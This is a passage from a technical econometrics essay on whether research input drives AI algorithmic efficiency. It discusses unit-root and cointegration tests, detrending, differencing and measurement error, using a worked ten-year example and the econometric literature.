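| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 | −1.85 | −4.19 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.64 | −2.20 | −4.35 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | none | none | none |

With three lags, the regression has as many coefficients as observations, so no test is possible. The estimate of $\gamma$ changes from −0.58 with no lags to −1.42 with two.

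Leaving out the lags is especially risky for efficiency data because measurement error is large. If a benchmark overstates the efficiency of one year's models, measured efficiency jumps and then drops back the next year, even if true efficiency is a random walk. That drop looks like a return to trend, so the test can reject a unit root that is really there. Ng and Perron (2001), in *Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests*, explain that errors that nearly cancel in this way require many lags, while the usual automatic criteria select very few. Schwert (2002), in *Tests for Unit Roots*, found by simulation that with more general errors, the tests no longer follow the published Dickey-Fuller tables in finite samples. So even a Dickey-Fuller statistic of −5 on ten yearly values of $y$ would be weak evidence of trend-stationarity.

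### Longer series often leave the question open

Economists argued for years about which kind of trend US output follows, even though they had far more data than anyone has on AI. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, fitted a model of each type to 162 quarters of output per person, from 1948 to 1988. Both fitted well, but they differed greatly in how long a shock lasts. After five years, 85% of the shock has disappeared in the trend-stationary model, while in the unit-root model it has grown to 1.6 times its original size and stays there.

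Rudebusch then generated 10,000 artificial histories from each model and ran the Dickey-Fuller test on each. The statistic for the real data was −2.98. The unit-root model produced a value at least that low 15% of the time, and the trend-stationary model produced a value at least that high 22% of the time, so neither model was implausible. A researcher who accepted a 15% risk of wrongly rejecting a unit root would therefore have had a 78% chance of recognising the trend-stationary model, and a lower chance at the usual 5% level. DeJong, Nankervis and colleagues (1992), in *Integration Versus Trend Stationarity in Time Series*, also blamed low power and concluded that it was premature to treat unit roots as an established fact about macroeconomic series.

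Rudebusch also gives a formula for the bias in the estimated persistence $\rho$. When the regression includes a trend, the estimate is too low by about $(2+4\rho)/T$ on average. With nine observations, a random walk, whose true $\rho$ is 1, would give an average estimate of about 0.33. The formula is only an approximation, and if anything it understates the bias when $\rho$ is close to 1. The estimate for $y$ in the ten-year example is 0.42. A random walk would typically give a similar estimate, so this doesn't show that efficiency loses more than half of any shock within a year.

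Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock's *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root* develops a modified Dickey-Fuller test that has substantially more power than the original when the series has an unknown trend. But no modification can make up for having only ten observations of a series whose shocks may take several years to fade.

Cochrane, in *Application of unit root tests*, objected to the common practice of testing a series, classifying it as one type or the other, and imposing that type on the rest of the analysis. One reason is that the tests have low power. Another is that the final standard errors leave out the chance that the classification was wrong. Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, valued the tests as practical ways to choose restrictions and approximations, not as ways to discover the true process. With ten yearly values of AI data, it is sensible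 to skip the classification, estimate the effect of research both with a time variable and in differences, and distrust any conclusion that appears in only one of the two estimates.

### Monthly data do not replace years

If deviations from trend take years to fade, collecting monthly values doesn't make it much easier to test whether they fade, even though ten years of data would then give 120 observations.

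Suppose half of each shock survives a year. Then $\rho$ is 0.5 in yearly data and $0.5^{1/12}$, or 0.944, in monthly data, and the monthly value is much harder to tell apart from 1. Ignoring small-sample bias, the typical size of the Dickey-Fuller statistic is $\sqrt{T(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)}$, where $T$ is the number of observations.

| Data | Observations | $\rho$ | Typical size of the statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
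| Ten years, yearly | 10 | 0.5 | 1.83 |
| Ten years, monthly | 120 | 0.944 | 1.86 |
| Ten years, weekly | 520 | 0.987 | 1.86 |
| Twenty years, yearly | 20 | 0.5 | 2.58 |

Going from yearly to weekly data raises the statistic by 2%, while adding a second decade of data raises it by 41%. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller calculated the power of such tests for samples with the same span but different frequencies, and found that over a wide range of cases, power depended more on span than on the number of observations. One test, which counts runs of rises and falls, quickly lost power once the data became too frequent.

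Tests on actual US output data show the same thing. *Further Investigation of the Uncertain Unit Root in GNP* applied a more powerful Dickey-Fuller test and a test of trend-stationarity to the post-war quarterly series and reached no definite conclusion. On annual data from 1869 to 1986, the same tests rejected a unit root but not trend-stationarity. The annual series has 118 values, fewer than Rudebusch's 162 quarters, but covers almost three times as many years.

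More frequent data also inflate the t-statistic in the levels regression. Chang, Lu and Park (2025) proved in *Understanding Regressions with Observations Collected at High Frequency over Long Span* that if the interval between observations shrinks fast enough relative to the growth in span, the standard test statistic goes to infinity and the regression becomes spurious. For AI, most monthly staff counts would also be interpolated from a few real ones, so they would add no information.

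### A change of pace looks like a unit root

Both tests compare a random walk with fluctuations around one straight line. A series that follows one line and then a steeper one fits neither description, and the tests tend to classify it as a random walk.

One version of $y$ with no random shocks grows by exactly 0.6 a year in the first half of the decade and exactly 1.0 in the second half, with a single increase of 0.8 in between. Its deviations from the best-fitting straight line are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. They drift down and back up, much as a random walk might. The Dickey-Fuller statistic is −0.38, far from rejecting a unit root, and the KPSS statistic is 0.26, which rejects trend-stationarity. Both tests therefore indicate permanent random shocks, even though the series has none.

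Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around a trend with a break, the standard tests cannot reject a unit root, however long the series is. Perron reanalysed a well-known collection of US economic series, allowing for a change in level at the 1929 crash, and also tested post-war output, allowing for a slower trend after 1973. With these breaks included, the tests rejected a unit root for most of the series.

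The objection to Perron's result is that he chose the break dates knowing how the series had moved. Even a random walk can seem to change course at some date, and a test that treats that date as known in advance overstates the evidence against a unit root. In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash*, Zivot and Andrews (1992) estimated the break date from the data, adjusted the critical values accordingly, and found less evidence against unit roots than Perron had.

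AI research has probably had a break of this kind, because staff counts omit the research that AI systems now do. Cunningham and colleagues use reported productivity gains among engineers to make a rough estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point rise in an index of model capabilities has made AI research about 9% more productive. They also see evidence that the effect is getting stronger. True research input therefore bends upward while a staff count stays on its old trend, so if efficiency responds, $y$ bends without a matching bend in the measured $x$.

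A unit-root test would tend to treat that bend as a run of favourable random shocks. Perron's remedy is hard to apply because coding agents are so recent that a yearly series has perhaps two values after the break, too few to establish a new slope. A researcher could include the AI labour in $x$ instead, but would then need to estimate how much research the systems do.

A one-off jump in a series' level causes similar trouble. In *Unit Root Tests and Mean Shifts*, Edmonds, O'Brien and Podivinsky (1992) examined the tendency of such shifts to hide stationarity in a range of unit-root tests. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured, could be such a jump.

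### What other technologies suggest

Since AI's record is too short, the best available evidence comes from technologies with longer records. Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series of costs and prices for products such as transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Many of these series have only 15 or 20 yearly values. They considered most of the series much too short for unit-root tests, so they pooled them and judged models by their forecasts.

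Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost, with one addition:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of cost, $\mu$ is the average yearly change, $v_t$ is this year's shock, and $\theta$ is the share of last year's shock that carries over into this year's change. If $\theta$ is positive, an above-average change tends to follow another above-average change. If $\theta$ is $-1$, each shock reverses completely the following year, as in a trend-stationary series with independent noise. Ordinary measurement error on top of a random walk also makes $\theta$ negative.

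Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each past date, estimating $\mu$ from the previous five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the random-walk formula predicts, but with $\theta = 0$ the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. Setting $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors well. At that value, a shock of 1 eventually moves the level by 1.63, and yearly changes have a serial correlation of 0.45.

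The evidence for permanent shocks is fairly strong, but the value of $\theta$ is uncertain. When Farmer and Lafond averaged estimates from the individual series, they got only 0.25, and they say that a single value for all technologies is probably wrong. Many of their figures are yearly averages, and averaging a pure random walk this way produces a serial correlation of about 0.25 in its changes, equivalent to a $\theta$ of 0.27. The averaging alone could therefore explain the lower estimate. They also excluded eight series with estimates of exactly 1 or −1 because the estimation had likely failed. Five of these are at −1, the value for a trend-stationary series. Short samples often give such estimates even when the series is not trend-stationary, so these five may well be random walks, but the pooled result does not rule out that some are trend-stationary.

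A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested whether cumulative production predicts costs better than time does. Cumulative production did only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Like AI research input, cumulative production tends to rise so steadily that its effect can't be separated from the effect of time.

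The evidence from the 53 technologies makes permanent shocks the better starting assumption for algorithmic efficiency too, since a discovery that reduces the compute needed to train one generation of models can normally be used for the next. It also suggests how large the shocks may be. The technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, and the standard deviation of their yearly changes was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For efficiency that triples each year, a log rate of 1.10, this implies a standard deviation of 0.86. With nine yearly changes and $\theta = 0.63$, the average growth rate would then have a standard error of about 0.38, so a 95% interval would run from growth by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year to a factor of 6.5, even if $A$ were measured perfectly.

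That calculation extrapolates the relationship beyond the sample, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year. Farmer and Lafond also used observed costs and prices, while the curve-fitting behind $A$ may have smoothed out its shocks. Their sample excludes technologies that failed to improve, and none of the 53 it includes had begun to carry out research on itself.

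Many AI series also track only the best result so far, such as the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. By construction, such a series can only improve or stay level. The ten shocks behind P and Q average zero and have no upward trend, yet their running maximum is 0.2, 0.2 and then 0.3 for the remaining eight years. The year 3 shock was temporary, but it stays in the record until a later result beats it, even if it was a measurement error. A record series can therefore look like a random walk with drift even when the underlying results fluctuate around a fixed line.

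## Remove the trend by a time variable or by differencing

The levels regression gave a slope of 1.99 in the ten-year example because both series rise. The simplest way to take out the rise is to add the year number $k$ as a second explanatory variable:

$$y_k = c + a k + b x_k + e_k$$

The slope $b$ now depends on whether efficiency was above its trend line in the years when research input was above its own. The coefficient $a$ captures any steady growth in efficiency that research input doesn't explain.

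### Adding the year

Another common method is to fit a trend line to each series and then regress one set of deviations on the other. Some economists of the 1920s preferred to include a time variable in the regression, because they feared that removing the trends first would remove part of the real relationship. Frisch and Waugh (1933), in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, proved that both methods always give the same slope.

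Write $S_{xy}$ for $\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)$, and likewise for the other pairs of variables. Least squares with both $x$ and the year gives

$$b = \frac{S_{xy} - S_{xk}S_{yk}/S_{kk}}{S_{xx} - S_{xk}^2/S_{kk}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations, and the denominator is the sum of the squared deviations of $x$. That is exactly what a regression of detrended $y$ on detrended $x$ computes. In the ten-year example,

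$$b = \frac{26.40 - 33 \times 66/82.5}{13.28 - 33^2/82.5} = \frac{26.40 - 26.40}{13.28 - 13.20} = \frac{0}{0.08} = 0$$

Adding the year to the regression can change the sign of the slope. In Frisch and Waugh's illustrative example of seven observations, the slope is −1.24 without the year and 0.48 with it.

The squared residuals in the ten-year example now add up to 0.32, with seven degrees of freedom (ten observations minus three coefficients). The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.32/7)/0.08} = 0.76$, and the 95% interval for $b$ runs from −1.8 to 1.8. The data are therefore consistent with research having no effect on efficiency, and also with an effect strong enough for progress to accelerate under full automation.

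Someone who detrends the series by hand has to correct the standard error. A program that receives only the two sets of deviations, and fits no intercept, will divide the residual sum of squares by nine instead of seven and report 0.67. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) proves the general rule for the correction, which here multiplies the variance by 9/7 and raises the standard error to 0.76. That is probably still too small, because the deviations are serially correlated (0.63 for $x$ and 0.38 for $y$). Kendall's formula suggests a standard error about 27% larger, or 0.96.

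The standard error is much larger than the 0.078 of the levels regression because the year accounts for 99.4% of the variation in $x$, which leaves only 0.08 of the original 13.28 to estimate the slope from.

R-squared does not show this. It is 0.994 with the year included and zero in the regression of deviations on deviations. Frisch and Waugh complained that their contemporaries took the higher figure as a sign of a better method, when it shows only that $y$ has a pronounced trend.

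### Taking yearly changes

If shocks are permanent, differencing is the better way to remove the trend. Subtracting last year's equation from this year's gives

$$\Delta y_k = a + b\,\Delta x_k + \Delta e_k$$

The constant $c$ drops out, and $a$, which was the coefficient on the year, becomes the intercept. The ten-year example has nine yearly changes:

| Change to year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
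|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta x$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $\Delta y$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Efficiency grew by an average of 0.9 both in the two years when research input grew slowly, by 0.3, and in the two years when it grew fast, by 0.5. The slope is therefore zero, with a standard error of 1.04 and a 95% interval of −2.5 to 2.5.

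Leaving out the intercept changes the result completely, giving a slope of 2.05 with a standard error of 0.20 and a t-statistic of about 10. Because the data are already differenced, this looks like the evidence a sceptic of the levels regression would ask for.

| Regression | Slope | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 1.99 | 0.078 | 1.81 to 2.17 |
| Levels, with the year | 0 | 0.76 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
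| Yearly changes, with an intercept | 0 | 1.04 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Yearly changes, no intercept | 2.05 | 0.20 | 1.6 to 2.5 |

Without an intercept, the slope is $\sum \Delta x\Delta y / \sum(\Delta x)^2 = 3.04/1.48$. The numerator comes entirely from the average yearly changes over the nine years, since $9 \times 0.4 \times 0.844 = 3.04$. This is the growth-ratio estimate again, and it would be nearly the same whatever order the yearly changes came in.

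### What the intercept stands for

The intercept is the efficiency growth that would occur without growth in research input. Erdil and colleagues list possible sources of such growth, including discoveries in neighbouring fields, better equipment, and, when the input series counts only people, more compute for experiments. For AI, the list should also include larger training runs, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues think explain much of the measured gain.

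Omitting the intercept sets all of these to zero. Because efficiency did grow, the regression then attributes the entire rise to research input and estimates only how much each unit of input contributed. It therefore assumes that research matters instead of testing whether it does.

Omitting the time variable is defensible because the balanced-growth equation behind the levels regression has no separate time term, so $a$ is zero under the theory. A researcher who is confident in the theory and in the measure of input can use that restriction to estimate $r$, but can't then cite the t-statistic of 10 as evidence for the theory.

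The trends themselves say only that

$$a + 0.4\,b = 0.8$$

This equation holds if the slope is 2 and there is no independent growth, or if the slope is zero and independent growth is 0.8 a year. If $b$ is the long-run return $r$, it exceeds 1 only if $a$ is below 0.4, that is, if less than half of the growth in efficiency would have happened anyway. Disagreement about $r$ is therefore largely disagreement about $a$, which growth-ratio estimates set to zero by assumption.

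### A correction that leaves the trend in

McCallum (2010) argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that the worry about spurious regressions is overdone, because any competent researcher would notice the serial correlation in the residuals and correct for it. The usual correction is to estimate the serial correlation $\rho$ and then regress $y_k - \rho y_{k-1}$ on $x_k - \rho x_{k-1}$, or something close to this. For unrelated random walks with 50 observations, a correction of this kind cut the false-alarm rate from 67% to 9%.

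But those random walks had no drift. If $x$ rises by 0.4 a year, then $x_k - \rho x_{k-1}$ still rises by $0.4(1-\rho)$ a year, and $y_k - \rho y_{k-1}$ rises too. In the ten-year example, the levels residuals have a serial correlation of about 0.5, and the correction gives a slope of 1.83 with a t-statistic of 17. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the corrected equation loses its constant and becomes a regression of yearly changes without an intercept. So the correction doesn't help here unless the researcher also includes the year as a regressor.

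### When a good fit disappears

Differencing can eliminate a close fit even in ordinary economic data. Granger and Newbold cite a British consumption regression, published by D. K. Sheppard in 1971, that covered only sixteen years, not many more than the AI series do. Using changes instead of levels cut its adjusted R-squared from 0.99 to −0.03.

The Durbin-Watson statistic went from 0.59 to 2.21. It is roughly $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the serial correlation of the residuals, so $\rho$ went from about 0.7 to −0.1. In the ten-year example, the statistic is 0.76 in levels and 1.32 in changes with an intercept. Sheppard's result is not isolated. *Consumption and Income* describes regressions between trended series that fit the level of consumption remarkably well but often predict its changes poorly.

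A relationship that disappears in differences is sometimes, but not always, spurious. A textbook chapter, *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, gives a spurious example. It regresses attendance figures on the GDP of Botswana and gets a p-value of $3\times10^{-29}$ in levels, but an R-squared of only 0.005 in changes.

Differencing can also hide a real relationship. Cochrane (2018), in *A Brief Parable of Over-Differencing*, regressed the velocity of money (national income divided by the money stock) on interest rates, using US data from 1959 to 2011. The slope should be positive in theory, because people hold less cash when interest rates are high. It was 0.136 in levels but only 0.018 in quarterly changes, and R-squared fell from 0.77 to 0.09. The relationship reappeared in four-year changes. Cochrane still believes the levels result, because the theory describes how much cash people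 hold at a given interest rate, not how quickly they adjust within a quarter.

Cochrane also concedes that most of the variation in the levels regression comes from a single rise and fall in inflation. The AI series have risen without a later fall.

### Measurement noise

Noise hurts a regression in changes much more than one in levels, because each yearly change contains two measurement errors but only one year's worth of real movement. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, derive the size of the effect for data on many firms or people. If the errors in $x$ have variance $\sigma^2$ and are independent from year to year, the estimated slope from changes over $j$ years tends to

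$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mathrm{var}(x_k - x_{k-j})}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is here the true slope and not the exponent in the law of motion.

Suppose the research input series in the ten-year example has a typical error of 3%. The last column below is the share of the variation in $x$ that would then be noise, which is also the share by which the slope would shrink towards zero.

| Form of the data | Variance of $x$ | Variance from noise | Noise share |
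|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 1.48 | 0.0009 | 0.06% |
| Deviations from trend | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 9% |
| One-year changes | 0.005 | 0.0018 | 36% |
| Two-year changes | 0.017 | 0.0018 | 11% |
| Three-year changes | 0.030 | 0.0018 | 6% |

An error of 5% would be enough to produce all the variation in the one-year changes. Outside estimates of laboratory staff are unlikely to be that accurate, let alone estimates of research compute.

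Errors do less damage if they persist from year to year. If a staff count always includes the same proportion of salespeople, for example, the error is constant in logarithms and differencing removes it. Bound and Krueger, in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared survey answers with payroll tax records and found that people's errors persisted from one year to the next. Even so, the share of variation in men's reported earnings that was real fell from 82% in levels to 65% in changes.

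Errors in $y$ are less harmful than errors in $x$. According to *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001), errors in $y$ widen the standard error but leave the slope unbiased if they are unrelated to everything else in the regression. That condition may well fail for AI. Researchers infer $A$ from estimates of training compute, so if they overestimate compute in some year, measured efficiency is too low. If their measure of $I$ uses the same compute estimates, it is too high in that year, and the two errors together bias the slope downwards.

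### Effects that arrive late

A regression of this year's change in efficiency on this year's change in research input also misses effects that appear in later years. Hiring raises staff counts at once, but new researchers need time to develop ideas, which appear in the efficiency series only when a laboratory releases a model that uses them.

Even if none of this is true, the law of motion implies a further delay, because more input raises the *growth rate* of efficiency and the gain takes time to build up. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, then $r = 2$, and a permanent increase of 0.1 in $x$ eventually raises $y$ by 0.2. If efficiency grows by 0.8 a year, about a third of that gain arrives within one year and 70% within three. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $r$ is still 2, but only 18% arrives in the first year. So a regression of one-year changes could give a slope far below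 1 when the true $r$ is 2, even with perfect data.

Adding the year to the levels regression reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Deviations from trend can last several years, which gives their effects more time to appear.

### Differencing a series that didn't need it

If efficiency fluctuates around a fixed trend, differencing creates serial correlation. A favourable shock raises this year's change and then lowers next year's by the same amount as it disappears. If the shocks are independent, the changes have a serial correlation of −0.5. In the nine yearly changes of Series P, the trend-stationary series from earlier, it is −0.50.

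*Estimation of a non-invertible moving average process* (Plosser and Schwert, 1977) used simulations to study this overdifferencing and concluded that the harm isn't serious if the researcher pays careful attention to the regression errors. A rough calculation supports this. If both series consist of a trend plus independent noise, the slope from yearly changes is only about 22% less precise in a long sample than the slope from detrended levels. The usual standard error doesn't reflect that loss, so a researcher who relies on it would be somewhat overconfident.

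The opposite mistake, fitting a trend line to a random walk, looks worse. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a random walk with no trend typically gives an R-squared of about 0.44 when regressed on time, however long the series. The deviations from the fitted line move in artificial cycles, and they show that those of two unrelated random walks tend to be spuriously correlated. A significant slope in the regression that includes the year could therefore still be spurious.

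In the ten-year example, the residuals from the regression in changes have a serial correlation of 0.26. Overdifferencing would tend to push it toward −0.5, so there is no sign of it here, though nine observations are weak evidence. Plosser and Schwert (1978), in *Money, income, and sunspots*, argued for estimating many economic models in changes. Since permanent shocks are also the better starting assumption for technology, a regression in yearly changes with an intercept is a reasonable default for AI.

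### Changes over two or three years

Longer intervals help with both noise and delay. In the ten-year example, the noise share falls from 36% for one-year changes to 6% for three-year changes, and a three-year change captures more of a slow effect. If the estimated slope rises steadily with the interval, either noise or delay could be the cause, and the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which.

Measuring changes over longer periods leaves fewer observations. Ten yearly values contain only four separate two-year changes, and the 95% interval for the slope is then −7 to 7. With three separate three-year changes, it is −29 to 29. If the changes can overlap, there are eight two-year or seven three-year changes, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.99 in both cases. But neighbouring changes share one or two years, so their errors are correlated and 0.99 is too small. Cochrane could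 use four-year changes because the data covered half a century.

### Why not detrend automatically?

Suppose research input drives efficiency and nothing else does. Their common trend is then the effect of input on efficiency, and it is by far the largest piece of evidence on the size of $r$. Adding the year to the regression removes that evidence.

Frisch and Waugh raise this objection with the example of sugar. If sugar prices fall steadily for years and people eat more sugar as a result, an economist may want to study the effect of that long decline, so removing it would be wrong. Adding a time variable is equivalent to detrending each series, so it also removes this long-run effect, though some of their contemporaries thought it would preserve it. When both trends are straight lines, no regression can separate the part of the trend in consumption that comes from prices from the part that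 would have occurred anyway. The data can help separate them only if prices also depart from their trend in a way that affects consumption.

In the ten-year example, research input departs from its trend by only about 0.1 in logarithms. If efficiency responded immediately to these departures with $r = 2$, a regression that includes the year and has independent errors would find a significant slope about 60% of the time. With $r = 1$, it would find one only about 20% of the time. We should therefore expect an insignificant slope after detrending for many plausible values of $r$, and it would be a mistake to report one as evidence that research has no effect.

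Granger and Newbold recommended differencing as a provisional rule for highly autocorrelated series but said it was not a universal solution. They suggested fitting one model in levels and another in changes, then interpreting the results together. Davidson and MacKinnon, in *A Simplified Version of a Differencing Specification Test*, turn this comparison into a formal test. If the model is right, both versions estimate the same slope, so a large gap between the estimates suggests a problem such as a missing variable. In the ten-year example, the slopes of 1.99 and zero are about 1.9 standard errors apart, which is not significant at the 5% level with so few observations.

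The choice of regression depends on what the researcher is willing to assume. Including the year makes sense if shocks to efficiency fade and research input has departed noticeably from its trend, for example because of a funding boom or a hiring freeze. Using yearly changes with an intercept makes sense if shocks are permanent, the input data are accurate, and research affects efficiency quickly. If the data are noisy or the effects are slow, changes over two or three years are better, as long as the series is long enough. Leaving out both the year and the intercept requires outside evidence that efficiency would not keep growing without growth in research input. Cointegration would be a reason to keep the levels only if the two series stay close for some reason other than their steady trends.

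## Test whether inputs and efficiency share a long-run relation

Two series are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some linear combination is stationary. Each series wanders without limit, but the gap between one and a fixed multiple of the other keeps returning to the same level. Banerjee, Dolado and colleagues (1986), in *Exploring Equilibrium Relationships in Econometrics through Static Models*, argue that cointegrated pairs must be rare because the same relation has to hold for a long time. If research input and algorithmic efficiency were cointegrated, the levels regression would be informative even though each series has a unit root.

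### What the Jones law predicts

In logarithms, the law of motion is

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta + \lambda x - \beta y$$

Suppose $\beta$ is positive and the growth rate of efficiency is stationary. Then the left side is stationary, so $\lambda x - \beta y$ must be too, even if $x$ and $y$ both have unit roots. The term $-\ln g_A/\beta$ in the equation behind the levels regression therefore acts as a stationary error, and $r$ is the slope of the long-run relation.

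The law also explains why the series move together over the long run. If efficiency gets ahead of research input, further gains become harder to find with the effort available, and efficiency growth slows until input catches up. Near the long-run relation, a gap closes at a rate of about $\beta g_A$ a year. With $\beta = 0.5$ and efficiency growing at 0.8 a year, half of the gap closes in 1.7 years. With $\beta = 0$, the gap does not close, and efficiency growth can be stationary only if research input stops trending or has no effect.

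For AI, the assumption of stationary growth is doubtful. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and that acceleration continues, the law could hold exactly without the two series being cointegrated.

The test result can also depend on which inputs are included. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found that from 1968 to 2019 US research capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers, grew by 3.4% a year while research labour grew by 2.1%. They warn that leaving out capital gives labour the wrong weight. In AI, this capital is mostly computing hardware. If permanent shocks make staff and compute drift apart, efficiency may be cointegrated with a combination of the two but not with staff alone.

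### Fast convergence, but only eventually

Let $e$ be the error in the long-run relation. The least-squares slope misses $r$ by

$$b - r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar x)\,e}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2}$$

If $x$ is a random walk, the denominator of the slope error grows like $T^2$. The numerator grows just as fast in a spurious regression, but only like $T$ if $e$ is stationary. In the stationary case, the slope error therefore shrinks like $1/T$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$, which econometricians call superconsistency. If $x$ also drifts upward, the error shrinks like $1/T^{3/2}$.

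A long-run relation between inputs and efficiency makes the estimated slope robust in long samples. Delayed effects, temporary measurement errors and feedback from efficiency to hiring all add stationary terms to $e$, but the movements in $x$ eventually outweigh them. The same problems can make a regression in yearly changes unreliable.

But we can't tell from a rate of convergence how large the error is in a given sample. In one simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, the true slope was −2 and 90% of each gap remained in the next period. The estimates averaged about −1.4 with 33 observations and about −1.5 with 66. Doubling the sample reduced the bias by only a fifth, but would have halved it if the theory applied to samples this short.

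With only ten observations, the slope is sensitive to where the series start. Suppose efficiency in the ten-year example had started at 37% of its long-run level, a gap of 1 in logarithms. With $\beta = 0.5$, its catch-up over the following years would add about 0.23 to the slope.

The conventional standard error is also too small, because the errors are serially correlated. Allowing for a serial correlation of 0.5 raises it from 0.078 to about 0.13, which gives an interval for $r$ of roughly 1.7 to 2.3. That interval is still above 1, so even this short example would be useful if we knew that the two series were cointegrated and that efficiency had no independent trend.

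### The Engle-Granger test on the ten-year example

Robert Engle and Clive Granger proposed testing for cointegration in two stages. The first is the levels regression, $y = 0.42 + 1.99x$, which leaves these residuals:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual $z$ | −0.42 | −0.22 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.18 | 0.02 |

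The second stage is a Dickey-Fuller test on the residuals. It regresses each yearly change in $z$ on the previous year's $z$, without a constant because the residuals average zero. The coefficient is −0.52 with a standard error of 0.25, so the test statistic is −2.09.

Least squares chooses the slope that makes the residuals as small as possible, so even the residuals from two unrelated random walks tend to return towards zero. The test therefore needs its own critical values. For two series, MacKinnon gives the 5% value as

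$$-3.336 - \frac{6.110}{T} - \frac{6.823}{T^2}$$

With $T = 9$ this is −4.10. However, MacKinnon warns that these values can be quite misleading when the series drift, as research input and efficiency do. The remedy is to add the year to the first-stage regression and use a different formula:

$$-3.781 - \frac{9.511}{T} - \frac{12.074}{T^2}$$

The threshold is then −4.99. In the ten-year example, adding the year to the regression reduces the slope on $x$ to zero, so the residuals are the deviations of $y$ from its trend line.

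| First-stage regression | Test statistic | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ on $x$ | −2.09 | −4.10 |
| $x$ on $y$ | −1.91 | −4.10 |
| $y$ on $x$ and the year | −1.79 | −4.99 |

The second row is there because the choice of dependent variable is arbitrary but changes the statistic. None of the three statistics is close to its threshold. These thresholds, like the earlier Dickey-Fuller one, are extrapolations.

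This failure to reject is almost no evidence on whether a long-run relation exists. Even if the series were cointegrated and every gap disappeared within a year, the first version of the test would typically produce a statistic of only about −3.7 from nine yearly changes. If half of each gap remained after a year, a rough calculation suggests that we would need about 25 years of data for an even chance of detecting the relation, and more if the test included the year.

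### Two trends can cancel without any link

In the ten-year example, $y$ rises by 7.6 over the decade, but the combination $y - 2x$ takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. It looks like a stable long-run relation with $r = 2$, but any two straight trends would produce one. If $x$ is $0.4k + u$ and $y$ is $0.8k + v$, then

$$y - 2x = v - 2u$$

The right side is stationary whenever $u$ and $v$ are, even if they are unrelated. For example, suppose interest raises the logarithm of a savings account balance by 0.05 a year. Subtracting $x/8$ from that logarithm removes the trend, although AI research has no effect on the account.

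Two trend-stationary series can't be cointegrated, because neither has a unit root. But the version of the test without the year would still reject "no cointegration" in a long enough sample. The procedure assumes the researcher already knows each series has a unit root, which ten observations can't establish.

For random walks with drift, the accumulated random shocks have to cancel as well as the drifts. If the shocks do cancel, that would be real evidence of a connection. Including the year in the first-stage regression isolates this evidence, because the year can absorb any difference in drift. It also drops the Jones law's restriction that efficiency has no trend of its own.

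Even convincing evidence of cointegration would not show that research drives efficiency. A common cause such as funding can also make the two series cointegrate if it follows a random walk. Or laboratories may hire more people because their models have improved, in which case it is research input that adjusts when the two series move away from their long-run relation.

### Johansen and bounds tests

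The Johansen test treats the two series symmetrically. It regresses the yearly changes in both $x$ and $y$ on last year's levels of both, and estimates how many independent combinations of the levels are stationary. None means no cointegration, one means cointegration, and two would mean that both series were stationary to begin with.

Each of the two equations has a constant and two coefficients on the levels. The simplest version therefore estimates six coefficients, plus two error variances and one covariance, from 18 yearly changes. Adding one lag of the changes raises the number of coefficients to ten and leaves 16 changes. With two lags there are 14 coefficients and 14 changes, so the equations fit perfectly and no test is possible.

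The bounds test, which Pesaran, Shin and Smith introduced in 2001, uses a single equation:

$$\Delta y_k = a + b_1 y_{k-1} + b_2 x_{k-1} + c\,\Delta x_k + e_k$$

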